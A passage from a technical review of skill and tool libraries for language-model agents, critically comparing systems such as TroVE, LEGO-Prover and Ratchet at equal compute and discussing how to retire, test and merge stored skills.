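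Comparing the two methods at an equal number of calls probably favoured TroVE. TroVE took 148 hours to run on the whole dataset and PRIMITIVE took 84, partly because PRIMITIVE can request all 15 programs in one batch.

The two-stage vote in TroVE's code put it at a disadvantage, however. In the earlier example, where each program was right 60% of the time, a single vote among 15 programs was right 79% of the time. Two stages of voting would lower this to 76%. The table compares both versions of TroVE with PRIMITIVE:

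| Subject | PRIMITIVE, 15 programs | TroVE, two-stage vote | TroVE, single vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 27% | 26% | 29% |
| Counting and probability | 24% | 24% | 27% |
| Geometry | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Intermediate algebra | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Number theory | 28% | 27% | 30% |
| Prealgebra | 33% | 29% | 32% |
| Precalculus | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| All of MATH | 24% | 22% | 25% |

The remaining one-point lead is not statistically significant, and it doesn't follow the pattern that reuse would produce. TroVE's largest lead is in precalculus, where the 2024 rerun saved no functions. Saved import statements or the variety of prompts could explain a lead there. TroVE's three prompts did produce more distinct answers per problem, an average of 5.5 compared with 4.8 for PRIMITIVE.

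Sesterhenn and colleagues also calculated how each method would score with a perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever at least one program produces it. TroVE would score 44% and PRIMITIVE 43%, so the toolbox hardly increased the number of problems the model could solve. Across five runs of each method, TroVE consistently solved 33 problems that PRIMITIVE never solved, and PRIMITIVE consistently solved 24 that TroVE never solved.

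Better selection could add far more than the one point the toolbox adds. Each method scores 19 points lower with the vote than with perfect selection, although no real system could close that whole gap without knowing the answers.

### LEGO-Prover at equal cost

LEGO-Prover's logs showed almost no reuse of lemmas across problems, but work on one problem might still have helped indirectly with another. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested a version in which each problem had its own store of lemmas and requests. They used GPT-4o-mini on 12 random problems, with up to 50 attempts at each. In each of two runs, the full system solved only one more problem than the version without sharing. For these extra problems, the only retrieved lemmas that might have helped were elementary, such as a² ≥ 0.

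Twelve problems are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and they provide less material for a shared library than the full dataset would. The researchers suggest that LEGO-Prover gains mainly from self-correction, since lemmas that fail the proof check go back into the queue for another attempt. A system can self-correct on each problem without keeping a library.

In 2025, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared the cost of LEGO-Prover with that of Draft-Sketch-Prove, an older method in which a model turns an informal proof directly into an Isabelle proof. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini and 14 times as much with o3-mini, a reasoning model. The evolver, which rewrites lemmas alongside the prover, accounts for part of the cost. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over three runs:

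| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover leads when each method gets the same number of attempts, but the lead disappears at equal cost. These models were each tested on a 10% sample of the test set, about 24 problems, so one problem changes the result by about four percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini, which was tested on the whole set, LEGO-Prover did worse even with equal attempts.

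At equal cost, LEGO-Prover got 4 to 17 attempts per problem, which may be too few to build a useful library. The researchers therefore also let Draft-Sketch-Prove run until it had cost about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. Draft-Sketch-Prove remained roughly level with LEGO-Prover on GPT-4o and well ahead on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers couldn't afford to complete this comparison with o3-mini.

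### How far these results extend

MATH may offer little to reuse. After reading through the problems, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that they are too varied for shared functions to help and that Python's existing libraries already cover what they have in common. If so, TroVE might still learn a useful toolbox for other tasks, even though the audit found that it didn't benefit from reuse on MATH.

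The table datasets are a better place to look, because their questions repeat the same operations. Sesterhenn and colleagues ran PRIMITIVE once on three of them:

| Dataset | PRIMITIVE, 1 program | PRIMITIVE, 15 programs | TroVE, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabMWP | 36% | 46% | 47% |
| WTQ | 18% | 25% | 21% |
| HiTab | 8% | 15% | 18% |

On TabMWP, TroVE often reuses functions, yet its published accuracy is only one point above PRIMITIVE's with 15 programs. A stored function for adding numbers improves accuracy little if the model can already write the sum correctly every time.

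TroVE keeps a three-point lead on HiTab that reuse might explain. These comparisons are preliminary because TroVE's figures come from the best of five runs, which favours it, and probably from the faulty vote, which puts it at a disadvantage.

These TroVE results also all come from one model with 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might write more general functions but need them less. The LEGO-Prover study found no direct reuse in successful proofs with GPT-4o or o3-mini, so a more capable model doesn't guarantee a reusable library.

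Neither TroVE audit tested whether shared functions make solutions easier for people to check. The time people saved in the original study doesn't depend on higher accuracy. The saving might be smaller compared with PRIMITIVE with 15 programs, because the selection rule could then choose the shortest of several programs that agree.

### What a fair test needs

The baseline should get the same compute as the system with the library, measured in model calls, tokens or money. That total should include the compute used to build the library, unless the researchers report it separately and state how many tasks it will be spread over. If the baseline gets less compute, the library can appear to help when the system only had more chances to find the answer.

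Researchers also need to count how often a skill is reused, excluding the task that produced it. In *Harness^2* (2026), the researchers removed a task's own entry from the finished library before running that task again, though they acknowledge that a second run may itself improve the result. A high count isn't enough either, as TabMWP shows. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a system for scientific problems often used the same tool 10 to 50 times or more, while most of the baseline methods' tools were used only once or twice. This is good evidence of reuse, but it doesn't measure how much reuse contributed to accuracy.

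The control should remove only reuse. Removing the library also shortens the prompt, so some researchers replace the retrieved skills with irrelevant ones of similar length. When Sha and colleagues tried this on their collection, skills found by keyword search never did better than the irrelevant ones. Giving the agent the correct skill made a decisive difference only when the model lacked the knowledge in that skill.

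Irrelevant skills can also lower performance, so an experiment needs a condition with no skills as well. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on 360 tasks involving live economic data. The agents completed 28.3% of the tasks with five retrieved skills, 24.4% with five random ones and 28.1% with none. Comparing retrieved skills only with random ones would have suggested a gain of about four points, although the library gave almost no benefit overall. It may have helped on the 150 tasks that matched a skill's source, where success was 48.0% with retrieval and 44.0% without skills.

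A poorly chosen placebo can help the agent, too. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026), the placebo for a news-writing skill gave general advice and left out the rules being tested. Even so, one model used a form covered by one of those rules in 15 of 43 news briefs with the placebo and in only 1 without it. The paper recommends taking a placebo from an unrelated activity if it is meant to have no effect.

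Repeated runs are necessary because agents' results vary by chance. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) compared a growing library with one that stayed empty. On tasks in the word processor Writer, the two runs already differed by 9.1 points while both libraries were empty. The later difference of 11.8 points is therefore weak evidence of any effect from the skills.

### Newer systems

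Three systems from 2026 come closer to a fair test. Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *ProofEvolve*, stored proofs checked by Lean, a program similar to Isabelle. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, built small libraries of general lemmas, also in Lean. Their team includes Xujie Si, who co-wrote both LEGO-Prover audits. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LAGO*, stored specialised agents for repairing software. Each team compared its system with a version that had no library or couldn't carry results over from earlier problems:

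| Test | With the library | Without it | With random or shuffled content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, theorems built from earlier ones | 19.8% | 7.3% | – |
| Ye and colleagues, 744 competition-style theorems | 53.4% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 154 inequalities | 67.5% | 35.7% | – |
| Wu and colleagues, 50 software problems | 60% | 48% | 56% |

The test on 744 theorems is the most convincing. The model made one attempt per theorem in every condition, and random proofs from the same library gave no benefit, so the gain came from retrieving relevant ones. Over three runs, the model had a total of 351 successes with the library where it had failed without it. In 92% of these, the new proof didn't copy a stored one word for word. Relevant proofs therefore seem to have helped mostly as examples. The audits of TroVE and LEGO-Prover looked for this indirect benefit and didn't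 find it.

The comparison leaves out the work of building the library, during which the model attempted up to 9,968 other theorems. The same amount of work would have allowed about 13 more attempts at each test theorem, which might have raised accuracy by more than 3.9 points. As more theorems share the library, the work of building it is spread across more of them. The larger gain in the first row shows that reuse can help when later problems depend on earlier ones, but the researchers designed those problems to have that dependence.

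DreamProver has the clearest count of reuse. It learned its lemmas from separate training problems, so every use in a test proof was a reuse. On average across three areas of mathematics, test proofs used 58% of the lemmas, and 71% of the solved theorems relied on at least one. The way the library was built also mattered. When the researchers removed both the repeated refinement and the step that groups related lemmas, the system solved 53 inequalities, compared with 55 without any library. DreamProver used fewer output tokens at test time than an earlier proving system, but that comparison leaves out the tokens used to learn the lemmas.

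The LAGO result is much less certain. LAGO completed six fewer of 50 tasks without its library and two fewer when the reused content was shuffled, but each success rate has a margin of error of almost 14 points. In a separate experiment, the system reused stored agents for 79 to 86% of the jobs it assigned, depending on the coordinating model. This high reuse rate doesn't show whether the stored content improved the work.

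*LIBRA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works with a catalogue of existing tools rather than writing new functions. It identifies which tools depend on others, so that a search can also return the prerequisites.

LIBRA checks each possible link between tools by running them in a test environment. For example, it can pass the output of one tool to another, then repeat the second call from the same starting state with an invented value or no value. If only the call with the real output succeeds, LIBRA records that the second tool depends on the first. When a user asks to move an alarm, an ordinary embedding search ranks phone.update_alarm first but the required phone.login 28th. LIBRA follows the recorded link and brings phone.login into the first 15 results.

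Adding the links to the same embedding search raised recall by an average of 7.9 percentage points across three benchmarks. The comparison isolates the effect of the links well, and searching with them needs no additional model calls, although building the library takes up to three calls per tool. But Li and colleagues measured only whether the search found the needed tools, not whether an agent then completed the task. To test the claim made for TroVE, they would have to run agents with each set of search results, on the same budget, and compare how many tasks the agents finish.

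## Retiring skills on measured results

TroVE trims its toolbox by counting uses. Some other systems also record whether each task succeeded and remove the skills with the worst results.

### Why use doesn't measure value

A rule that keeps the most-used skills can keep harmful ones, because how often an agent uses a skill depends heavily on the skill's description, which may attract requests the skill handles badly. Suppose a library holds a broad skill for "spreadsheet tasks" and a narrow one for repairing date columns. The agent uses the broad skill on 300 tasks and succeeds in 50% of them, but would have succeeded in 60% without it, so the skill causes 30 more failures. It uses the narrow skill on only 10 tasks, where the skill raises success from 20% to 80% and adds six successes.

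Li cites a benchmark, SkillFlow-Bench, in which agents used skills often without necessarily benefiting from them. Removal by results tries to detect this in four steps:

1. After each task, the system logs which skills the agent received and whether it succeeded.
2. It computes a score for each skill from this log.
3. It waits until the skill has enough recorded uses for the score to be meaningful.
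4. It retires the skill if the score is too low. If the library has a size limit, the system may also evict the lowest-scoring skill to make room for a new one.

### The Library Drift experiment

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, tested such a rule in a system called Ratchet. They started with 378 short Python problems from the benchmark MBPP+ and dropped about 273 that Claude Opus 4.7 had solved in all five trial runs. They drew 100 of the rest at random, 60 for learning skills and 40 for measuring progress. Ratchet then worked through all 100 problems in each of 100 rounds.

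For each problem, a search shortlists skills, and a model call picks one of them or none. Opus 4.7 then writes a solution in a single attempt, without running it. If an attempt with a skill fails, another call, the critic, judges whether the skill helped or hurt. When at least three failures share a pattern, the model can write a new skill for it, following a guide on how to write skills. Ratchet adds at most two skills per round and scores each one by its record:

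score = (successes − failures) / trials

Ratchet retires a skill if its score is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. For example, 45 successes and 55 failures give a score of −0.10. The library can hold at most 50 active skills, and when a new one would exceed this cap, Ratchet evicts the lowest-scoring skill.

Averaged over three runs, the pass rate on the 40 evaluation problems rose from 0.258 at the start to 0.584 in the last ten rounds. When Ratchet wrote skills but never gave them to the model, the pass rate didn't change, so the gain depended on using the skills. The full system made about 14,500 model calls per run, compared with 10,000 without skills, and took 6.5 hours instead of 2.3.

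The table shows how the result changed when the researchers altered one part of Ratchet at a time. The gain is the average pass rate in the last ten rounds minus that in the first ten, with the standard deviation across three runs:

| Version | Gain | Active skills at the end | Skills removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.328 ± 0.018 | 50 | 89 |
| Skills never given to the model | +0.002 ± 0.005 | 42 | 15 |
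| Top search result used, with no model call to choose | +0.077 ± 0.065 | 42 | 69 |
| No writing guide | +0.187 ± 0.036 | 50 | 84 |
| Hasty retirement | −0.019 ± 0.010 | 2 | 51 |
| Similar failure patterns not combined | +0.374 ± 0.023 | 50 | 76 |
| No check for patterns already covered | +0.363 ± 0.033 | 50 | 94 |
| Cap of 100 skills | +0.317 ± 0.110 | 100 | 55 |
| Writing guide renewed every ten rounds | +0.372 ± 0.017 | 50 | 131 |

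Ratchet's gain fell by 0.251 without the model call that chooses a skill, and by 0.141 without the writing guide. Zhang and colleagues call the guide the most valuable component because of the 0.141 drop, but by their figures the call mattered more. Without the call, Ratchet gave the model a skill for 98% of the evaluation problems instead of 73%. The ability to use no skill may therefore have been as important as the quality of the library.

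Removing either check for duplicates did no harm. The researchers suggest that the writing guide already keeps skills consistent and that the checks also rejected useful skills. But they removed only one check at a time, and their settings also list a filter for similar skill files, which seems to have stayed on. They expect explicit checks to matter more in larger collections of tasks.

With the cap at 100, the average gain was similar, but the three runs varied more, from 0.172 to 0.440, compared with 0.303 to 0.343 for the full system. The cap may have caused the wider spread, but three runs are too few to be sure.

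The evaluation problems may also have influenced the library. In the version with no model call to choose a skill, the critic judged an average of 5,740 failures per run. The 60 learning problems provided only 6,000 attempts. If the model passed about a quarter of them, as it did on the evaluation problems, about 4,500 would have failed, so the critic probably judged failures on the evaluation problems too. If those judgements led to new skills, the reported gain overstates how well the skills work on new problems.

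### Retiring skills too soon

The hasty version retired any skill with a score of zero or less after only 20 trials. The library shrank to two skills, and the entire gain disappeared.

The evidence that the pass rate fell below its starting level is much weaker. It changed by −0.005, −0.027 and −0.025 in the three runs, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.11. Pass rates in individual runs already ranged from 0.175 to 0.350 by chance before any version had skills.

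The hasty version also changed both the number of trials and the threshold, so it's unclear which change caused the harm. Both versions were strict because they scored a skill by how often the model passed with it, rather than by how much the skill helped. If p is the pass rate with the skill, the score is 2p − 1. A skill that raised the pass rate from 26% to 44% would score −0.12, and even the full system would retire it.

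The following table gives the chance that each version retires a skill at its first check, assuming independent trials:

| True pass rate with the skill | Full system (100 trials, threshold −0.10) | Hasty version (20 trials, threshold 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 18% | 59% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 24% |

On problems that start with a 26% pass rate, all three skills would be major improvements, but the hasty version would still retire more than half of the skills that raise the pass rate to 50% and about a quarter of those that raise it to 60%.

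### No test of unlimited growth

*Library Drift* argues that libraries without limits gradually fill with poor skills until the agent does worse than it would with no library. Its experiment didn't test this, because every version capped the library at 50 or 100 skills and kept retirement on. The only version that performed worse at the end than at the start had two skills left, so it can't show that having too many is harmful.

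The experiment is therefore good evidence that a managed library can help with a fixed set of problems and that careless removal can destroy the benefit. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the retirement rule, because the cap may have removed many of the skills. If Ratchet used a skill for 73% of all problems, the full system recorded about 7,300 uses. At most 73 skills could then have reached the 100 trials needed for retirement, so at least 16 of the 89 removed skills must have been removed for another reason.

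Zhang and colleagues also support their argument with results from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which human-written skills added 16.2 percentage points and model-written skills added nothing. But in the model-written condition, an agent wrote new skills for each task just before solving it, then worked with only those skills. Skills didn't accumulate between tasks, so the comparison can't show what accumulation does.

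The revised version of the benchmark has 87 tasks. Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of models and agent programs. Model-written skills, tested on three combinations, lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes failed to discover the skills they had just written, used up effort writing them or followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. The figures in *Library Drift* differ from the revised ones, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing results across versions because the tasks have changed.

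People had also matched the human-written skills to the tasks. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), almost all the evidence on how much skills help comes from skills that people matched to tasks.

### A guarantee that rules out nothing

*Library Drift* also gives a mathematical guarantee that the library can't lower the expected pass rate by more than τ + ε + Cδ, compared with using no skills. Here τ is the retirement threshold (0.10), ε is the allowed error in a skill's score, C is the cap (50), and δ is the probability that a skill's score is wrong by more than ε.

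The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to be from its true value. For n trials with outcomes between a and b, it gives:

P(error of at least ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²)

A success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, so b − a is 2. With 100 trials and an error of 0.20, the bound is 2 × e⁻², or about 0.27. If only overestimates of a skill matter, it is half that, about 0.14. The proof adds the bounds for all 50 skills, which gives 13.5, or 6.8 with the smaller figure. Both totals are above 1, so the proof guarantees nothing here.

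The paper's appendix avoids this by setting δ to 0.001 while keeping ε at 0.20. These values are consistent only if outcomes range from 0 to 1, so the researchers seem to have used the wrong range for their score. With the correct range, a δ of 0.001 requires an ε of about 0.39. The guaranteed floor would then be 0.54 below the no-skill pass rate, instead of the 0.35 given in the appendix.

Even the stated floor has no practical meaning here, because subtracting 0.35 from the no-skill pass rate of 0.258 gives a negative number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose but say it rules out unlimited decline, which is already impossible because a pass rate can't fall below zero. With their other settings unchanged, a floor above zero would require about 1,300 trials per skill.

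The proof also assumes that a skill's score equals the change it causes in the pass rate. Suppose a skill lowers the pass rate from 90% to 60%. Its score is still +0.20, so Ratchet keeps it. More trials wouldn't fix this, because the log contains no comparison with attempts made without the skill.

### Comparing attempts with and without a skill

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, identify two reasons why a skill's record of successes can mislead. A skill can look better than it is if the agent mostly uses it on easy tasks. A useless skill can also get credit for a success if the agent retrieved it together with a useful one.

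Their system, TrackRL, solves both problems with random assignment. It trains a model by having it attempt the same task several times, and for each attempt it decides at random whether to include each retrieved skill. It then compares the success rates with and without the skill, giving more weight to larger and more balanced comparisons:

weight = (attempts with × attempts without) / (attempts with + attempts without)

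Suppose the model attempts a hard task eight times. It succeeds in three of four attempts with the skill and one of four without it, a difference of 0.50 with weight 2. On an easy task, all six attempts with the skill and both attempts without it succeed, a difference of 0 with weight 1.5. The skill's estimated utility is (2 × 0.50 + 1.5 × 0) / 3.5, or about 0.29. Ratchet's formula would give the skill 0.80 for its nine successes and one failure, although six of the successes were on the easy task.

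TrackRL doesn't remove a skill until there are enough comparisons to judge it. After that, it removes the skill as harmful only if the upper end of the skill's utility estimate is below zero. It retires a skill for whole tasks if the skill adds nothing and the model already succeeds reliably without it. The library can exceed its size limit when every skill is either useful or still under evaluation.

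In one run, TrackRL removed a skill whose utility had fallen to −0.11 and retired another when the model's estimated success rate without it reached 0.97. It kept a third with a utility of only 0.07 because 310 comparisons indicated that the small benefit was probably real. Most removals in that run, however, were due to the cap.

Randomizing attempts is easy during training, when the model repeats each task anyway, but an agent at work usually does a task once. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) saves problems from a developer's past coding sessions and replays them with and without a skill. It also tests rules, which are notes that Claude Code loads automatically when the agent opens certain files.

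Giampieri measured the same set of skills and rules twice and got pass rates 3.3 percentage points apart. The tool reached the expected verdict on six of eight items he tested for deletion, but on only two of the four he had planted to test it. It kept one useless skill, which the agent never opened, because two tasks happened to pass less often without it.

The tool never deletes a skill that the agent hasn't used in its tests, since there is no evidence about what the skill does. This protects rarely needed skills, but unused ones remain in the list and take up context.

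*SkillBrew* (2026) also reruns tasks without one skill, then has a language model read the attempts made with and without it and decide whether to keep, rewrite or remove the skill. Rewriting may save many skills. In *SkillForge* (2026), people who classified the reasons for retirement attributed 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the environment, to an overly rigid order of steps. Such a skill may contain sound advice and need only looser instructions.

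### Grace periods, gates and graveyards

Other systems remove skills with simpler scores but add protections. Hellin, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration*, built an agent that answers questions about digital models of buildings. It can store up to 16 Python tools. When it exceeds this limit, it deletes the tool with the highest deletion score:

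deletion score = (1 − call rate) / 2 + (1 − success rate) / 2

The call rate is the share of questions for which the agent used the tool, and the success rate is the share of those uses that contributed to a correct answer. A grace period protects new tools. Because popularity makes up half of the score, the rule can protect bad tools, as in this invented example:

| Tool | Call rate | Success rate | Deletion score |
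|---|---|---|---|
| Popular but unreliable | 90% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Rarely needed but reliable | 2% | 95% | 0.515 |

The agent would delete the reliable tool before the unreliable one. Hellin and colleagues didn't test the deletion rule separately. With the stronger of their two models, neither tools nor documentation measurably changed accuracy, so better deletion could have helped little with that model.

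SELM, the system that Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, developed, tests changes before they enter the library. It evaluates each proposed library on a separate set of tasks and accepts it only if the score improves. It also keeps a running utility score for each skill:

new utility = 0.6 × old utility + 0.4 × average result on the latest tasks

This score adapts quickly, since the last five updates determine 92% of it, but a few unlucky batches can also give a good skill a low score. SELM retires skills with low utility and skills that its reviewing model has voted down more often than up. Retired skills go to a "graveyard", which prevents new skills from using the same names, but the same bad advice could still return under a different name.

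Removing the gate lowered accuracy more than removing any other single part. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.5% with the full system and 42.5% without the gate, slightly less than the 44.3% it scored with no skills. Accuracy fell to 46.3% without the utility score and to 50.4% without the graveyard. Hu and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives new skills a trial period. It divides tasks into families, with one shared skill for all tasks and specialised skills for individual families. A new specialised skill must first improve results in repeated runs without breaking tasks that the agent already solved reliably. The skill then becomes an "apprentice", which the agent can use while the system continues to revise it.

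The system retires a specialised skill only after its results on a fixed set of tasks show a sustained decline from when it joined the library. Using the same tasks each time prevents a run of harder work from making the skill look worse. Unlike SELM, the system keeps retired skills as drafts for later revision. Removing this option lowered scores by an average of 7.2 points.

### What happens without removal

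Three systems provide more direct evidence about removal than *Library Drift*, because their researchers switched it off or weakened it:

| Test | With removal | Without removal |
|---|---|---|
| TrackRL, household tasks with skills available | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| TrackRL, same tasks with skills withheld | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| EvoMoSkill, average of three benchmarks and three models | 74.8% | 65.0% |
| SELM, spreadsheet tasks, without the graveyard | 56.5% | 50.4% |

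In the TrackRL test, Zhu and colleagues kept adding skills but never removed any. The larger loss appeared when they withheld the skills after training, which suggests that the model had learned to rely on them. An agent whose model stays fixed can't develop this reliance, so the loss of 6.2 points with skills available is more relevant to it, though that result also came from a model trained with the unmanaged library.

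EvoMoSkill's results are the most consistent: without retirement, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in all nine combinations of benchmark and model. But its libraries held at most four to seven specialised skills, so overcrowding is an unlikely explanation. More likely, a declining skill kept its place and blocked a better replacement. Raising the limit to 12 skills while keeping retirement changed the average score by only 0.3 points. The SELM comparison is harder to interpret because the graveyard both takes skills out of use and prevents their return.

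These results show that removal can help even in small libraries, but not how much harm thousands of unmanaged skills would do or whether the same rules would work at that size.

Removal can also be safe without improving results. *Beyond Gain* (2026) compared methods for retiring skills whose content the model already knew. None of the methods caused a measurable loss on benchmark tasks, while deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 27.0). A maintainer could use such a method after switching to a stronger model. When Giampieri moved a set of four skills and rules from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5, the set's benefit fell from 66.7 points to 5.6, and his tool marked two of the four as removable.

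### Too little evidence for each skill

All these rules need results for individual skills, but most skills in a large library have few. Ratchet could collect thousands of results because it repeated the same 100 problems 100 times. An agent that does 20 tasks a day, using one skill for each, would need 250 days to try each of 50 skills 100 times, even if it used them equally often. Rarely needed skills would take much longer.

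A hundred trials are also too few to detect a moderate effect. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of tasks without a skill and 50% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a maintainer would need nearly 400 attempts with the skill and as many without it. If the skill raised success to 60% instead, nearly 100 of each would be enough. Replaying tasks can therefore identify skills that make a large difference, but testing every skill in a large library for small effects would be too expensive for most maintainers.

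Small samples also produce the most extreme scores. Zhu and colleagues found that skills with very high or very low utility estimates tended to have few comparisons, and that estimates moved toward zero as evidence accumulated. A strict cap that evicts the lowest-scoring skill will therefore tend to remove new skills that had bad luck. A grace period measured in uses rather than time would protect them, even if the agent rarely needs them.

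Logging results more selectively can make each one more informative. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) counts a task as evidence about a skill only if the situation the skill addresses arose. For example, a skill for reproducing software faults gets no credit or blame when the agent never tries to reproduce one.

Near-duplicates make the shortage worse because they divide the evidence for one procedure among several skills. If an agent spreads 100 uses evenly over five copies, each copy gets only 20 trials, the number at which Ratchet's hasty version made its decisions. TrackRL therefore rejects a new skill if it closely resembles an active skill or one already removed as harmful.

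## Merging and compressing overlapping skills

If one of two overlapping skills can do everything the other does, a maintainer can delete the other. Often, though, each skill contains something the other lacks, and deleting either would lose part of what the agent has learned. Merging replaces such skills with one more general skill, in four steps:

1. Find skills that overlap.
2. Write one skill that covers them all, usually by turning the differences between them into parameters.
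3. Retest the new skill on every task the originals served.
4. Redirect everything that called the originals to the new skill, then retire the originals.

A single function that takes the column name as a parameter replaces the separate functions that average apple prices and pear prices, and the questions about both fruits become its tests.

### How two ratio tools become one

*Transductive Visual Programming* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, TVP, that carries out all four steps automatically. TVP answers questions about sizes and distances in photographs, such as how many cabinets would equal the combined height of a sofa and a television. For each question, GPT-4o writes several short programs that call basic tools, for instance to locate an object or estimate its distance from the camera. TVP stores the best program if a judging model rates it highly enough. When the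 solutions to at least four similar questions share a pattern, a model can turn that pattern into a new tool.

Different groups of questions can produce tools that do almost the same job. TVP made compute_3d_ratio for comparing two objects and compute_3d_group_size_ratio for comparing groups of objects. It merges such tools as follows:

1. A language model looks for tools that it rates as at least 95% similar in function.
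2. TVP collects every stored solution that used any of them.
3. The model writes a more general tool, in this case compute_objects_size_ratio, and rewrites each of those solutions to call it.
4. TVP runs the rewritten solutions, all of which must finish without an error. If an answer changes, a model looks at the photograph and judges whether the new answer is acceptable. At least 85% of the answers must be unchanged or acceptable.
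5. TVP marks the old tools as deprecated and keeps the rewritten solutions.

The 85% threshold allows merging to lose some functionality, although Wu and colleagues present the retest as a guarantee against any loss. If 20 stored solutions used the old tools, a merged tool could pass with three wrong answers. The retest also can't detect problems with uses that don't appear in any stored solution.

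After three passes over 501 questions, TVP had made 61 tools and kept 11 active. It scored 33.3%, compared with 31.7% for a version that could look up stored solutions but had only the five basic tools. The difference is about eight questions, and in the first pass the full system was no better (31.3%). The comparison measures the effect of the whole tool library rather than merging alone, because Wu and colleagues didn't run TVP with merging switched off.

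Retesting is easier if skills come with their own tests. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can store tests with a skill's code, in which case it adds the skill to its library only after the tests pass. A merged skill could inherit the tests of the originals, and running those would take less work than repeating every old task. Written procedures without code are harder to retest. For these, the agent relies on weaker checks, such as trial runs and feedback from the task that produced the skill.

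### Finding skills that belong together

Similar wording is a poor guide to which skills to merge. "Copy orders older than a year to the archive" and "Move orders older than a year to the archive" differ by one word, but only the second removes the orders from the live database. If the two were merged carelessly, an agent using the merged skill could remove orders that should have stayed.

In *SkillCorpus*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills with similar embeddings are duplicates in a large public collection. They merged pairs automatically only above a cosine similarity of 0.995, and had a language model judge 66,751 pairs between 0.90 and 0.995. The model confirmed only 25.4% of these as duplicates. If the model was right, merging every pair above 0.90 would have wrongly combined about 50,000 pairs.

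The opposite error is to miss skills that do the same thing in different words, such as column_mean and average_field in the earlier example. In *Super Library Agent*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding such code. Their agent writes a series of related applications and moves the code they share into a common library. The library averaged 433 lines when the agent grouped pieces of code by their embeddings, and 815 lines when a language model summarised each piece and picked matches from the summaries. The summaries describe what the code does, so they can match even if the code looks different.

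Mathematical formulas allow a more exact test for overlap. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrowLibm, a tool that searches scientific software for mathematical functions worth an expert's time to implement. It uses Herbie, a program that finds faster or more accurate ways to compute a formula. Many candidates are the same function written differently. For example, (1 + x) · y becomes x · (1 + y) when x and y swap names, so GrowLibm counts them as one.

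Other candidates are different functions that can still replace each other. If the library has log(1 + x·y), it doesn't need log(1 + x), because setting y to 1 gives the same result. The replacement also works the other way, but for some pairs it works in only one direction:

| First function | Second function | Can the first replace the second? | Can the second replace the first? |
|---|---|---|---|
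| log(1 + x·y) | log(1 + x) | yes, with y = 1 | yes, with x·y as its input |
| x⁶ | (cos x)⁶ | yes, with cos x as its input | no, because cos x never exceeds 1 |

GrowLibm tests whether one candidate function can replace another. It runs Herbie as if one function already had a perfect implementation, then checks whether Herbie can compute the other with more than 95% accuracy. It repeats this for every pair in a batch of 25 candidates and records which functions can replace which. It keeps one function from each group whose members can replace one another, unless a function outside the group makes them all redundant.

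This method depends on formulas having an exact meaning, so a program can't use it to prove that two written procedures for preparing a report are equivalent. A maintainer can still apply the directional test by trying each skill on the other's tasks. If only one succeeds on both sets, that is the one to keep.

A special case can also be worth keeping when a general function covers it. The expression log((1 + x)/(1 − x)) recurs throughout PROJ, a library for map projections. Herbie can compute it accurately from standard logarithm functions, but an expert's version is substantially faster because it only has to handle the small values of x that occur in map calculations.

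### When shared code saves more than it costs

Research on program synthesis had a numerical rule for creating shared functions before language-model agents kept skill libraries. Sung and colleagues trace this work from DreamCoder (2021) and Stitch (2023) to LILO (2024), which added a language model. These systems look for patterns that recur in a collection of programs. In simplified form, they keep a shared function if the code it saves is longer than the function itself:

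n × (a − c) > f

Here n is the number of uses, a is the length of the code that each use replaces, c is the length of a call, and f is the length of the function. Suppose a 45-token function replaces 40 tokens of code with an 8-token call. Each use saves 32 tokens, so the function pays for itself from the second use:

| Uses | Tokens without the function | Tokens with the function |
|---|---|---|
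| 1 | 40 | 53 |
| 2 | 80 | 61 |
| 5 | 200 | 85 |

The same reasoning applies when a library already has two functions and a maintainer wants to merge them. Suppose each has 45 tokens, the merged function has 60, and every call needs 3 more tokens for an extra argument. Merging removes 30 tokens from the definitions but adds 3 to each call, so it shortens the code only if there are fewer than ten calls. By this measure, merging is least useful for the functions that programs call most.

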